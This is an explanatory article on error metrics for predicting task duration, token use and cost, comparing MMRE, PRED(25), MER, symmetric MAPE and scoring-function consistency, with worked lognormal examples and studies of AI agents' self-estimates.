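# Error metrics for AI predictions of task duration and effort

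## What is predicted, and why the measure of error matters

An error metric is a number that measures how far a set of predictions was from the actual outcomes. Several metrics are in common use for predictions of how long a task will take or what it will cost, and the choice of metric can change which of two forecasters appears better. People have long made such predictions, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps using tools, now make them about their own work.

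Recent studies seem to conflict on whether these agents overestimate or underestimate what a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, and most of the answers were too high (83%, 66% and 63% for the three agents). Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models how many tokens they would need to fix real software bugs, and every model's answers were mostly too low. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and providers bill by them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked models how much budget they still needed and found more underestimates than overestimates in all 20 pairings of a model with a test environment.

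The direction of these errors comes from counting, so it doesn't depend on the metric, but how bad they look does. A very common measure divides the size of the error by the actual value. If a task takes 60 minutes, an estimate of 240 minutes, four times too high, is off by 300%, while an estimate of 15 minutes, four times too low, is off by only 75%. This measure therefore makes an agent that overestimates its time look far worse than one that underestimates its tokens by the same factor. In some settings a high estimate may do more harm than a low one, but the measure should then be deliberately designed to reflect that.

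### Time, tokens, steps and money

For a single task, x is the estimate and y is the actual value. Comparing the two requires first defining y.

Wall-clock time is the elapsed real time from the start of a run to its end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured it with a timer outside the agent's working environment, which ran from when the agent received the task until its session ended. That interval includes test suites, downloads and waits for a busy server, as well as the model's own writing. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's interface and 20 seconds on consumer hardware. The prompt does not specify which of these applies, so an agent's estimate of its own wall-clock time is partly a guess about hardware it cannot observe.

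A token count avoids that problem but has another, because an agent normally sends its whole history back to the model at every step (one call to the model) and so pays for the same text many times. Suppose the first call reads 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 to the history. With n calls, the total input is 10,000n + 2,000 · n(n − 1)/2. Ten calls read 190,000 tokens and twenty read 580,000, so an agent that predicts ten calls but makes twenty underestimates its input tokens by a factor of about three. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds its forecasting method around this effect and counts all the input and output tokens that the provider bills. Lin and colleagues count only the fresh tokens of each turn. Both call the result token use, but the two numbers can differ greatly for a long run.

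An agent's cost in dollars depends on the types of tokens it uses as well as their number. Output tokens cost the most, and providers steeply discount input they have recently processed and cached. Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached input was still the largest part because there was so much of it. Agents can also spend money on things other than tokens. In one of Lin and colleagues' environments, the agent runs a simulated warehouse and has to predict how many dollars it will spend, how many weeks it will take and how much storage space it will use.

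The time an agent takes can be almost unrelated to the number of tokens it uses. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports measurements of ten agent applications. In half of them, work outside the language model, such as searches, database operations and running code, dominated the time to completion. An agent can wait forty minutes for a test suite while using hardly any tokens. An agent could therefore overestimate the minutes and underestimate the tokens it needs for the same task.

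Another possible target is the time a skilled person needs for a task, which evaluators often use as a measure of the task's difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, notes that there are many ways to measure human time and that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Human time is also a poor proxy for how many tokens an agent will use. In Bai and colleagues' study, experts had sorted bugs by how long a developer would need to fix them. The ranking agreed only modestly with token use (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 6.7% of the "under 15 minutes" bugs took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

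The wording of the question matters for the same reason. In a preliminary experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the model Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself. The question "How long will this take?" is incomplete unless it specifies whose time is meant and how that time is measured.

### Who makes the prediction

Self-prediction is when an agent predicts the time, tokens, steps or cost of its own work. It is attractive because the agent can look at the files and tools it is about to use. Bai and colleagues let their agents inspect the code and run commands before answering, but for two of the eight models, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task.

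A separate model can make the forecast instead. TokenCast is a set of decision-tree models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on records of earlier runs. It makes no calls to a language model, needs about 33 milliseconds of computing per run, and revises its forecast each time the agent finishes a step. But someone must first collect the records, and the recorded tasks must resemble the ones being forecast.

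Human predictions have the longest record. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) covers 61,817 tasks from software projects. The person responsible for each task estimated beforehand how many minutes it would take and recorded the actual figure afterwards. On average, the actual time grew as the estimate raised to the power 0.85, so an estimate ten times longer went with a task only about seven times longer. These minutes count only direct effort, excluding lunch and meetings, whereas an agent's wall-clock time includes every pause. A comparison of human and agent forecasters that ignores this difference would compare errors on two different quantities.

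### Skew, and the 60-minute task

Durations, token counts and bills cannot fall below zero and have no upper limit. A run that usually takes an hour can finish at most an hour early, but it can easily finish five hours late. The distributions of all these targets are right-skewed, with a hump on the left and a long tail on the right.

The causes of delay also tend to multiply each other's effects. A slow server stretches every call, and a misread bug report adds more calls, each with a longer history to process. A factor therefore expresses the uncertainty more naturally than a number of minutes. For example, "an hour, give or take a factor of three" means anything from 20 minutes to three hours. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs on the same bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

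The standard model for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide, explains that the lognormal arises when many effects multiply, just as the bell curve arises when they add. Its two parameters are μ, the mean of the natural logarithm of y, and σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm (log-sd for short). *Operating-Room scheduling under uncertainty*, which applies the model to surgery, explains that μ determines the typical duration and σ controls how much durations vary.

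*Percentages of Cases in Operating Rooms of Sufficient Duration* contains a lognormal curve for the duration of one type of robot-assisted prostate operation, and the fit is excellent. The median is 274 minutes, and 5% of operations take less than 176 minutes, which is the median divided by 1.56. The curve is symmetric in factors, so the matching upper limit is the median multiplied by 1.56, or about 427 minutes. In minutes the limits are not symmetric, because the lower is 98 from the median and the upper is 153. The log-sd is about 0.27.

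An agent's task is usually much harder to foresee than a routine operation. Take a task whose duration is lognormal with a median of 60 minutes and σ = 1, and call it the 60-minute task. One standard deviation is now a factor of e, about 2.72. Roughly two thirds of runs take between 22 and 163 minutes, and 19 out of 20 take between 8 minutes and about seven hours. There are three reasonable ways to name a single "expected" duration for it:

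| | Meaning | Formula | 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | the most likely duration, where the curve peaks | e^(μ − σ²) | about 22 minutes |
| Median | half of all runs are shorter, half longer | e^μ | 60 minutes |
| Mean | the average over very many runs | e^(μ + σ²/2) | about 99 minutes |

The mode, median and mean are all valid answers to "how long will it take?", though here the mean is four and a half times the mode. An agent that reports the mode will overrun 84% of the time. Someone paying for a hundred such runs needs the mean, because the runs will take about 165 hours in total, while a hundred times the median is only 100 hours. But the mean is a poor guess for any single run, since about 69% of runs finish sooner.

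Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, points out that people who ask for an "estimate" rarely specify whether they want the mode, median or mean. His example is a project with a mode of 162 hours, a median of 209 and a mean of 236. The three values are closer together in this example because σ is only about 0.5. As σ approaches zero, they converge and the choice between them stops mattering.

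A σ of 1 looks plausible for a forecast made before the task starts, because the agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study missed by typical factors of 2.6 to 3.8. The repeated runs in Bai and colleagues' study suggest a smaller value. If four runs of the same task typically span a factor of two, the log-sd is only about a third. But that includes only the variation between runs by the same agent on the same task. A forecaster who has read only the description is also uncertain how hard the task is, and σ has to include that uncertainty.

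The lognormal is still a convenient choice, and real tails may be heavier than the lognormal's. Ouyang and colleagues mention work that uses the log-t distribution, a heavier-tailed relative, for the length of single model responses.

### Accuracy, bias and discrimination

A forecaster can be good in one respect and poor in another. Suppose three tasks take 5, 20 and 80 minutes. Alice estimates 15, 60 and 240 minutes, while Bob estimates 20 minutes for each.

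Accuracy depends only on the size of the error, not its direction. Alice is always off by a factor of three. Bob is off by a factor of four, then exactly right, then off by a factor of four again, so his typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of about 2.5. Bob is more accurate by this measure, and his lead is bigger in minutes, with an average error of 25 minutes against Alice's 70.

Bias is the direction of the error. Alice's estimates are all three times too high. Bob has no bias when errors are measured as factors, because his one overestimate and one underestimate cancel out.

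Discrimination is the ability to tell long tasks from short ones. Alice has perfect discrimination and Bob has none. Anyone with a record of Alice's past estimates could divide her next one by three and do very well, but no such correction would fix Bob's estimates. Alice is the better choice for scheduling a queue of jobs even before the correction, although her typical error factor and her average miss in minutes are both worse than Bob's.

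In real studies too, estimates can correlate with actual values and still be too high or too low overall. Garikaparthi found that GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too high, even though they rose with the actual durations (a correlation of 0.55). Bai and colleagues had to plot predicted against actual values to see that the token estimates were too low, because the correlations could not show this.

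The purpose of the metric determines which of these properties should matter most. If the purpose is only to describe a predictor, a report can include all three, and the main requirement is that readers understand the numbers.

The measure of error matters more when choosing between predictors, because the choice has to rest on one number. Ouyang and colleagues used mean absolute error, the average miss in tokens. For GPT-5.4 on the same collection of software bugs that Bai and colleagues used, TokenCast's forecasts before the start missed by 144,000 tokens on average, slightly less than the 152,000 for the agent's self-predictions. But measuring error in tokens gives large tasks heavy weight. TokenCast's average miss was 32,200 tokens on a set of long-document tasks and 8,000 on a set of exam questions. As a share of average token use, however, the error was only 4.2% for the long documents,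 against 15.8% for the exam questions. If a predictor were chosen by its error in tokens across both sets, the choice would depend mostly on the long documents.

A poor measure of error does the most damage in training. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model to predict its remaining budget, with a reward that depended on how its predicted range compared with the actual figure. Training like this moves a predictor towards whatever scores best. If the score is the error divided by the actual value, averaged over predictions, a predictor that has all the available information about the 60-minute task will still learn to predict far less than an hour.

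## Relative error and its preference for low estimates

The measure that would teach a predictor to answer too low is the magnitude of relative error (MRE). For a single task, it is the size of the miss divided by the actual value:

MRE = |y − x| / y

If a task takes 60 minutes, estimates of 45 and 75 minutes both have an MRE of 0.25, or 25%. Researchers summarise the MREs of many tasks in several ways. MMRE is the mean, which forecasters outside software engineering call MAPE (mean absolute percentage error). MdMRE is the median, so a few enormous errors have little effect on it. PRED(25) is the share of tasks with an MRE of at most 25%. Lower is better for MMRE and MdMRE, and higher is better for PRED(25).

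In the earlier example, Alice and Bob estimated three tasks that took 5, 20 and 80 minutes. Alice's estimates were all three times too high, so each has an MRE of 2. Her MMRE and MdMRE are also 2, and her PRED(25) is zero. Bob estimated 20 minutes every time, which gives MREs of 3, 0 and 0.75, an MMRE of 1.25, an MdMRE of 0.75 and a PRED(25) of one third. Bob scores better on all three summary measures. But if Alice's estimates had all been three times too low instead, each MRE would have been 0.67, and she would have beaten Bob on both MMRE and MdMRE.

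### Origins and thresholds

Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy* traces MMRE and PRED in software engineering to work by Conte, Dunsmore and Shen in 1985. Researchers building models to predict the effort a software project would need had no agreed way to tell a good model from a bad one, and the new measures gave them one. According to Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues in *What accuracy statistics really measure* (2001), almost everyone who studied software metrics by then relied on MMRE and, to a lesser extent, PRED.

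Forecasters already had MMRE under the name MAPE, and Jørgensen suspects that the new name helped to cut software researchers off from the forecasting literature. If so, they may have missed a warning about the metric's bias. Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors* credits Armstrong with pointing out, also in 1985, that MAPE has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values".

By custom, a good model has an MMRE of at most 0.25 and a PRED(25) of at least 75%, though Jørgensen gives the MMRE limit as 0.2. Researchers often cite Conte, Dunsmore and Shen for these thresholds, but Jørgensen checked their paper and found no supporting evidence, only statements, for example that most researchers had concluded that the PRED threshold was acceptable.

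The thresholds also don't adjust for how predictable the tasks are. The robot-assisted prostate operation has a log-sd of about 0.27. By calculation, a scheduler who knows its distribution exactly and always predicts the median will have an MMRE of about 0.22, which passes, but a PRED(25) of only 65%, which fails. For the 60-minute task, with a log-sd of 1, the same approach gives a PRED(25) of 20%. Nobody can reach 75% on lognormal tasks unless the log-sd is below about 0.22. A mediocre model can therefore pass on predictable tasks while a better one fails on unpredictable tasks.

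### Why a low estimate is safer

An estimate cannot be less than zero, so an underestimate can miss by at most the actual value and its MRE cannot exceed 1, while the MRE of an overestimate has no upper limit. An estimate that is too high by a factor f has an MRE of f − 1, and one that is too low by the same factor has an MRE of 1 − 1/f. The first is f times the second, so the imbalance grows with the size of the error.

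| Size of the error | MRE if too high | MRE if too low |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 10% | 9% |
| Factor of 1.25 | 25% | 20% |
| Factor of 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Factor of 3 | 200% | 67% |
| Factor of 10 | 900% | 90% |

This can rank very low estimates above moderately high ones. An agent whose estimates are all a hundred times too low has an MMRE of 0.99, which is better than the 1.00 of an agent whose estimates are all double the actual values. In a less extreme case from Jørgensen, a project manager estimates 1,000 hours. If the project takes 3,000 hours, the MRE is 0.67, but if it takes 590 hours, the MRE is 0.69. By this measure, the estimate is better when the project takes three times as long as planned, and Jørgensen doubts that many people in the industry would agree.

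Taking the median MRE instead of the mean helps only when large overestimates are rare. A forecaster who is consistently too high by a factor of three has a mean and median MRE of 2, while one who is consistently too low by the same factor has 0.67.

PRED(25) comes much closer to treating high and low estimates equally. It accepts an estimate that is too high by a factor of up to 1.25 or too low by a factor of up to 1.33. But it ignores the size of any error outside those limits. As Kitchenham and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish a model that misses by 26% from one that misses by 260%. For agents that typically miss by a factor of three, almost all the interesting differences lie outside the limits.

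### The 60-minute task

The asymmetry would matter less if forecasters could do nothing about it. But a forecaster who is uncertain can reduce the expected MMRE by deliberately answering low. The 60-minute task (lognormal, with a median of 60 minutes and σ = 1) shows how much there is to gain. The table gives calculated scores, over very many runs, for people who know the distribution exactly and differ only in which number they report:

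| Answer | Minutes | Expected MMRE | MdMRE | PRED(25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mode | 22 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 13% |
| Median | 60 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Mean | 99 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 18% |

Someone who knows nothing about the task and always estimates zero gets a better MMRE than someone who reports the true median. An estimate of zero always misses by the full actual value, so its MRE is always exactly 1. The median, 60 minutes here, does worse because of the short runs. Its MRE is about 1.7 when a run takes 22 minutes but only 0.63 when a run takes 163 minutes. A run is as likely to take less than 22 minutes as more than 163, so the smaller relative errors on long runs do not make up for the larger ones on short runs.

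An estimate of zero scores better than the median once σ exceeds about 0.93, where one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.5, and better than the mean once σ exceeds about 0.75. These levels of uncertainty are plausible for an agent that has read only a task description. An MMRE near 1 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since it could come from a well-informed forecaster with difficult tasks or from one with no information.

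The same incentive affects plausible estimates, not only an estimate of zero. Someone who reports the median of the 60-minute task can reduce their expected MMRE by about 40% by dividing every estimate by 2.7, without learning anything new about the task. Most of their estimates would then be too low.

Among the answers in the table, the median scores best on both MdMRE and PRED(25), although the answers that would score best overall are also slightly low, at about 49 and 58 minutes respectively. The most popular of these summaries therefore rewards underestimation most strongly.

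Skew strengthens MAPE's preference for low estimates, but the preference exists without it. *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) illustrates this with an ordinary six-sided die. For someone who must predict every roll with the same number, the prediction with the lowest MAPE is 2 (SAS, *tumbling dice*, 2011), although the mean and median are both 3.5 and that might be a reasonable choice. Always predicting 2 gives a MAPE of about 52%, compared with about 71% for 3.5, mainly because 3.5 is off by 250% whenever the roll is 1.

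Kolassa and Martin warn against using MAPE to choose a forecasting method or to reward accuracy. SAS points out that forecasters who are paid to minimise MAPE and can do the mathematics will deliberately forecast too low, and their company may keep running out of stock. Similarly, a scheduler for AI agents that chose its predictor by MMRE might keep running out of time or budget.

### Choosing between prediction models

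In these examples, the forecaster knows the true distribution and picks an answer to suit the score. In practice, researchers more often compare finished models that nobody designed to exploit MMRE. MMRE can still lead them to choose a worse model, because some models produce lower estimates than others.

Simulation is a good way to test whether MMRE selects the best model, because the researchers generate the data and know which model is right. Foss, Stensrud and colleagues ran such a test in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* (2003) and found that MMRE does not always select the best model. According to Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, the competing models were linear, and several other common accuracy measures also failed to consistently pick the better of two models.

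Suppose that the actual effort of each project is lognormal with a log-sd of 0.6. A correct model predicts the true median for each project, a second model predicts half the median, and a third predicts double. Their expected MMREs are 0.54, 0.50 and 1.45, respectively. With enough projects, a researcher who compares the models by MMRE will choose the one that predicts half the median, and more data won't correct this because MMRE itself favors low estimates.

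The same group's earlier working paper, *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), stated the finding more strongly than the published version. It concluded that MMRE "does not select the best model" and that 15 to 25 years of results on prediction models were unreliable. The published version added the word "always" and cast "some doubt" on earlier conclusions. The milder wording is more accurate, because MMRE usually selects a model that is much better than the others and is untrustworthy mainly when the models differ in how high their estimates are.

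Real project data show a similar pattern. Kitchenham and colleagues predicted the effort of 81 software projects from their size in three ways. Ordinary least squares fits the line that minimizes squared errors, median regression fits the line that minimizes absolute errors, and the logarithmic model applies least squares to the logarithms of effort and size. The last column of the table below gives the typical ratio of estimated to actual effort.

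| Method | MMRE | PRED(25) | Median of x / y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.70 | 42% | 1.05 |
| Median regression | 0.65 | 42% | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.90 |

The logarithmic model has the best MMRE of the three methods but the worst PRED(25). Its typical estimate was about 10% too low, as expected given MMRE's bias toward low estimates. Kitchenham and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods' absolute errors in hours, so the logarithmic model's clear advantage appeared only in relative error.

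Kitchenham and colleagues base their explanation on z, the ratio of estimate to actual. Since MRE equals |z − 1|, MMRE is the average distance of z from 1, and PRED(25) is the share of z values between 0.75 and 1.25. They therefore argue that MMRE describes the spread of z and PRED(25) describes its kurtosis, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks, and that neither really measures accuracy. A set of predictions can have a small spread and a flat peak, so it isn't surprising that the two measures disagree.

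This account is helpful but somewhat oversimplified, because MMRE and PRED(25) each mix several properties of the z values, and a reader cannot recover those properties from the single figure. MMRE measures spread only when the z values centre on 1. Alice's z is 3 for every task, so it has no spread, but her MMRE is 2. Kitchenham and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias can have this effect, and add that a model with such a bias may be worth keeping because the bias is easy to correct. PRED(25) depends on spread as well as shape. It fell from 65% for the prostate operation to 20% for the 60-minute task, although both distributions are lognormal and differ mainly in spread.

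Kitchenham and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution of z, the ratio of estimated to actual effort, or of the plain errors, as a boxplot, which shows the middle, the spread and the extreme values together. They also warn that z is lopsided, because underestimates all fall between 0 and 1 while overestimates can fall anywhere above 1. Methods that avoid overestimates therefore score better on summary statistics of z, even though underestimates are usually the more serious problem for a software project.

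Replacing MMRE would not have settled every dispute about which model is best. Researchers typically compared a regression model with a machine-learning model by predicting each project from the others in a single data set, then summarising the errors with an accuracy measure. Myrtveit and colleagues tested this whole procedure in their own simulation and concluded that it was unreliable. This may help to explain why some published studies found that regression beat estimation by analogy with past projects and others found the opposite.

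### When relative error is good enough

MMRE has lasted for good reasons. It has no units, so it is the same whether a team records its work in hours or months. Most people immediately understand "off by 20%". It also gives small and large tasks comparable weight, because an error of one month on a ten-month project counts the same as an error of ten months on a hundred-month project. Myrtveit and colleagues, who otherwise criticize MMRE, accept that it is independent of units and seems to be independent of scale. They reject the claims that it allows fair comparisons across data sets and across all types of model.

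Relative error is independent of scale, which is valuable for predictions about AI agents because the tasks that use the most tokens no longer dominate the average. However, it can give too much weight to tasks that finish unexpectedly quickly. If an agent estimates ten minutes for a task that takes 30 seconds, the MRE is 19, which adds as much to the average as 19 tasks with errors of 100% each.

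The preference for low estimates also becomes negligible when errors are small. An estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.1 has an MRE of 10%, against 9% for one that is too low by the same factor, a difference that would rarely affect a decision. The incentive to lower an estimate deliberately shrinks too. For a lognormal task, reporting the median gives an expected MMRE e^(σ²/2) times as high as reporting the mode. With σ = 0.1, both scores are about 0.080, and the median's is only half a percent higher. The difference is about 4% with σ = 0.27, as for the prostate operation, and 65% with σ = 1.

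A hospital scheduling routine operations, or a team whose estimates are normally within 10% or 20%, can use MMRE without much harm. Predictions about agents are much less accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents typically missed by a factor of about three, and at that size an overestimate has three times the MRE of the matching underestimate. GPT-5's typical sixfold overestimate in Garikaparthi's study has an MRE of 500%, while an estimate six times too low would have one of only 83%.

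Several of the 2026 studies of agents describe errors in other ways, such as the average miss in tokens or a correlation. But percentage error is still common in machine learning more broadly, sometimes where it makes no sense. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, regularly came across papers at leading conferences and in leading journals that used unsuitable evaluations, including MAPE for data with values between −1 and 1. MAPE is unsuitable there because it divides by numbers close to zero, which is a separate problem from its preference for low estimates. Hewamalage et al. attribute the misuse to researchers treating MAPE as a generic measure of error without asking whether it suits their data, a habit that could cause either mistake.

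Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, defend the measure on different grounds. They show that if effort is approximately lognormal, MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely effort (the mode), though not for estimates of the median or mean. On this view, the mode's low score on the 60-minute task is no defect, because the mode is what forecasters should estimate when MMRE is used. That is correct, but it helps only if the forecasters knew to report the mode. An agent asked only "How long will this take?" could reasonably answer 60 minutes (the median) or 99 minutes (the mean), and MMRE would penalise it for not estimating the mode.

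## Matching the measure to the mean, the median or the mode

Two agents with the same knowledge of a task can give different estimates because one reports the median and the other the mean. An error measure then scores one as more accurate, even though neither knows more. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a general theory of this problem, which explains why MMRE favours low estimates and how to work out which estimate any other measure favours.

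### From a distribution to one number

A forecaster who is uncertain how long a task will take has, at best, a distribution, meaning a view of how likely each possible duration is. Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally state the whole distribution, but people filling in a budget or a calendar usually need one number. The forecaster therefore has to pick a summary, such as the mean, median or mode.

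The prediction with the lowest expected error for a given distribution depends on the error measure. It may be the mean, the median or the mode. Someone who reports a different summary will score worse on that measure over many runs, however well they know the task.

So if the request specifies neither the summary (mean, median or mode) nor the measure, a bad score could mean that the forecaster knew too little or just read the question differently. Gneiting writes that asking for "some" forecast and then applying "some" measure "is not a meaningful endeavor". The evaluator should either announce the measure in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best answer under it, or ask for a specific summary and use a measure that rewards reporting it.

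When the error measure doesn't match the statistic being forecast, a constant guess can beat an informed forecast. Gneiting showed this in a simulation where three imaginary forecasters predicted a volatile asset's value 100,000 times. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. The optimist always answered 5, and the pessimist always answered 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error and won on percentage error by a factor of 18. The optimist won when the error was relative to the forecast. Gneiting then added Mr. Bayes, who knew no more than the statistician but reported the number that minimized the expected error under each measure. Mr. Bayes tied with the statistician on squared error and beat everyone on the other three measures.

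This argument applies to whatever process produces an answer, even if the person or language model has no distribution in mind. Over many tasks, a process scores better on a measure when its answers lie near the best answer for that measure, and training a model on the measure pushes its answers the same way.

The choice of measure may rarely matter in practice when comparing similar statistical methods, but it can matter when comparing people's judgments. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison of forecasting methods, found only small discrepancies between the rankings that different measures gave. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) compared 28 software professionals who had estimated the same 30 maintenance tasks. Four of them were among the best on both PRED(25) and mean absolute error, but another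 who was among the best on PRED(25) had the largest mean absolute error of all 28.

### Consistency and elicitability

Gneiting's term for an error measure on a single task is a scoring function, S(x, y), which turns an estimate and an actual value into a penalty. A scoring function is consistent for a quantity, such as the median, if reporting the true value of that quantity always gives the lowest expected penalty. In symbols, if t is the true median and x is any other answer, then

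E[S(t, y)] ≤ E[S(x, y)]

for every distribution under consideration. It is strictly consistent if no other answer can tie. A quantity is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it, so that an evaluator can give forecasters a reason to report it honestly.

The mean, the median and every percentile are elicitable, but the variance is not, because if two distributions share the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. A task that always takes 10 minutes and a task that always takes 100 minutes both have zero variance, but if a coin toss decides which of the two an agent gets, the variance is large.

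The average duration of the slowest 5% of runs, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, is also not elicitable. Gneiting proved that no scoring function is strictly consistent for it over any reasonably broad class of distributions. Someone who wants one number for how long the slow runs take is better off asking for the 95th percentile, which is elicitable.

### Deriving the best answers

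A small example is enough to derive the main results. Suppose a task is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 minutes.

**Squared error**, (y − x)², has an expected value that splits into two parts:

E[(y − x)²] = variance of y + (mean of y − x)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best answer makes the other part zero. That answer is the mean, here 40 minutes.

**Absolute error**, |y − x|, is lowest on average when the estimate is the median, here 20 minutes. Raising the estimate by one minute reduces the error by a minute on every run that takes longer and adds a minute on every run that takes less. The change therefore helps until the estimate reaches the median, because up to that point more than half of the runs take longer than the estimate.

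**MRE** is absolute error divided by y, so the same reasoning applies with different weights. A one-minute change in the prediction counts 1/10 for the 10-minute run, 1/20 for the 20-minute run and 1/90 for the 90-minute run. The shortest run has 62% of the total weight, more than the other two together, so the best answer is 10 minutes. In general, the best answer under MRE is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to the original density divided by y. As *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes, this median is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower.

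Reweighting a lognormal density by y^β gives another lognormal with the same σ, but with μ + βσ² in place of μ. Dividing by y means β = −1, so the new median is e^(μ − σ²). For the 60-minute task, that is 60/e, or about 22 minutes.

Squaring the percentage errors before averaging them rewards low answers even more. Gneiting's formula for this measure gives about 13 minutes as the best answer for the 60-minute task. Yet in three business surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. Gneiting warns that it tends to support "severe underforecasts" and suggests that businesses reconsider it.

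### Repairs to relative error

The magnitude of error relative to the estimate (MER) is |y − x| / x. Dividing by the estimate corrects MRE's weak penalty for overruns. The project that took 3,000 hours against an estimate of 1,000 had an MRE of only 0.67, but its MER is 2, which matches the usual description of it as 200% over. However, MER limits the penalty for overestimates instead. It exceeds 1 only when the actual value is more than double the estimate, so an overestimate always has an MER below 1, however large the error.

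Finding the best answer under MER takes one extra step, because the forecaster chooses the number that the error is divided by. The formula can be rewritten as

|y − x| / x = y · |1/y − 1/x|

MER is an absolute error between reciprocals, with each run weighted by its duration. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the runs but doesn't change which one is in the middle, so the best answer is the median of a distribution reweighted by y. In the small example, the 90-minute run has three quarters of the weight, so the best answer is 90 minutes. For the 60-minute task, β is now +1 and the best answer is 60e, or 163 minutes. About 84% of runs finish sooner than that. In a mirror image of MRE's most absurd result, an estimate of one year for the 60-minute task has an expected MER of about 1.00, which is better than the true median's 1.13.

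Balanced relative error divides the absolute error by the smaller of the estimate and the actual value. This removes the asymmetry, because an estimate that is off by a factor of f scores f − 1 whether it is too high or too low. But the score has no upper limit in either direction, so one very bad estimate can dominate the average. An estimate that is off by a factor of 100 scores 99, as much as 99 estimates that are each off by a factor of two.

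Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) was also meant to remove the asymmetry of MAPE. It divides the miss by the average of the estimate and the actual value, so it too depends only on the factor by which the estimate is wrong. However, it can never exceed 200%, so it barely distinguishes large errors from much larger ones. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 scores 164%, and one that is wrong by a factor of 100 scores 196%.

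For the 60-minute task, the best answer under both symmetric measures is 60 minutes. The logarithm of a lognormal duration has a symmetric bell curve, and these measures penalise an error on that scale equally in both directions, so the best answer is the centre of the curve, which is the median. Without that symmetry, the best answer can differ from the median. For the task that takes 10, 20 or 90 minutes, the best answer under balanced relative error is about 24 minutes, although the median is 20. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) calls what sMAPE rewards in general "a complete mystery".

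MdMRE and PRED(25) are not averages of errors, so they need a different calculation. PRED(25) counts the runs whose actual duration lies between x/1.25 and x/0.75. This window has the same width on a logarithmic scale for every x, so for a lognormal task it contains the most runs when its midpoint on that scale is the median, which happens when x is about 3% below the median. MdMRE works the same way, with a window just wide enough to contain half of the runs. For the 60-minute task, this window extends to an MRE of 59%, and the best estimate is 19% below the median.

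The table gives the best answer under each measure for a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of the 60-minute task. "Miss" means |y − x|.

| Measure | Definition | Best answer for the 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| MRE (averaged as MMRE) | miss / actual | 22 minutes (the mode) |
| MdMRE | median of the MREs | about 49 minutes |
| PRED(25) | share of MREs up to 25% | about 58 minutes |
| Absolute error | miss | 60 minutes (the median) |
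| Balanced relative error | miss / smaller of estimate and actual | 60 minutes (the median) |
| Symmetric MAPE | miss / average of estimate and actual | 60 minutes (the median) |
| Squared error | miss² | 99 minutes (the mean) |
| MER | miss / estimate | 163 minutes |

The highest answer is more than seven times the lowest, even though the forecaster has the same knowledge in every row, and someone evaluating agents could not ignore that difference. For the robot-assisted prostate operation, where σ is only 0.27, the best answers under the same measures range from about 255 to 295 minutes, a difference a hospital could ignore.

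The best answer for PRED(25) in the table is close to the median, even though Jørgensen's 2019 paper pairs measures of this type with estimates of the most likely effort. That pairing works if the tolerance is a fixed number of minutes. Gneiting explains that the best answer is then the midpoint of the fixed-width window that contains the most runs, which approaches the mode as the window shrinks. With a tolerance of five minutes either way, the best answer for the 60-minute task is about 23 minutes. But PRED(25) has a percentage tolerance, so its window is wider for longer durations. Narrowing the tolerance from 25% to 5% moves the best answer from 58 minutes to 59.9, towards the median and further from the mode. Jørgensen asked the 28 professionals for their most likely effort and judged them partly by PRED(25), which for lognormal tasks would have rewarded an estimate close to the median.

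An evaluator can also change the measure without changing the target. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and it remains so if the evaluator first applies the same increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both the estimate and the actual value. This changes how much weight each task gets but not which answer is best. For the mean, squared error has a relative counterpart:

y/x − ln(y/x) − 1

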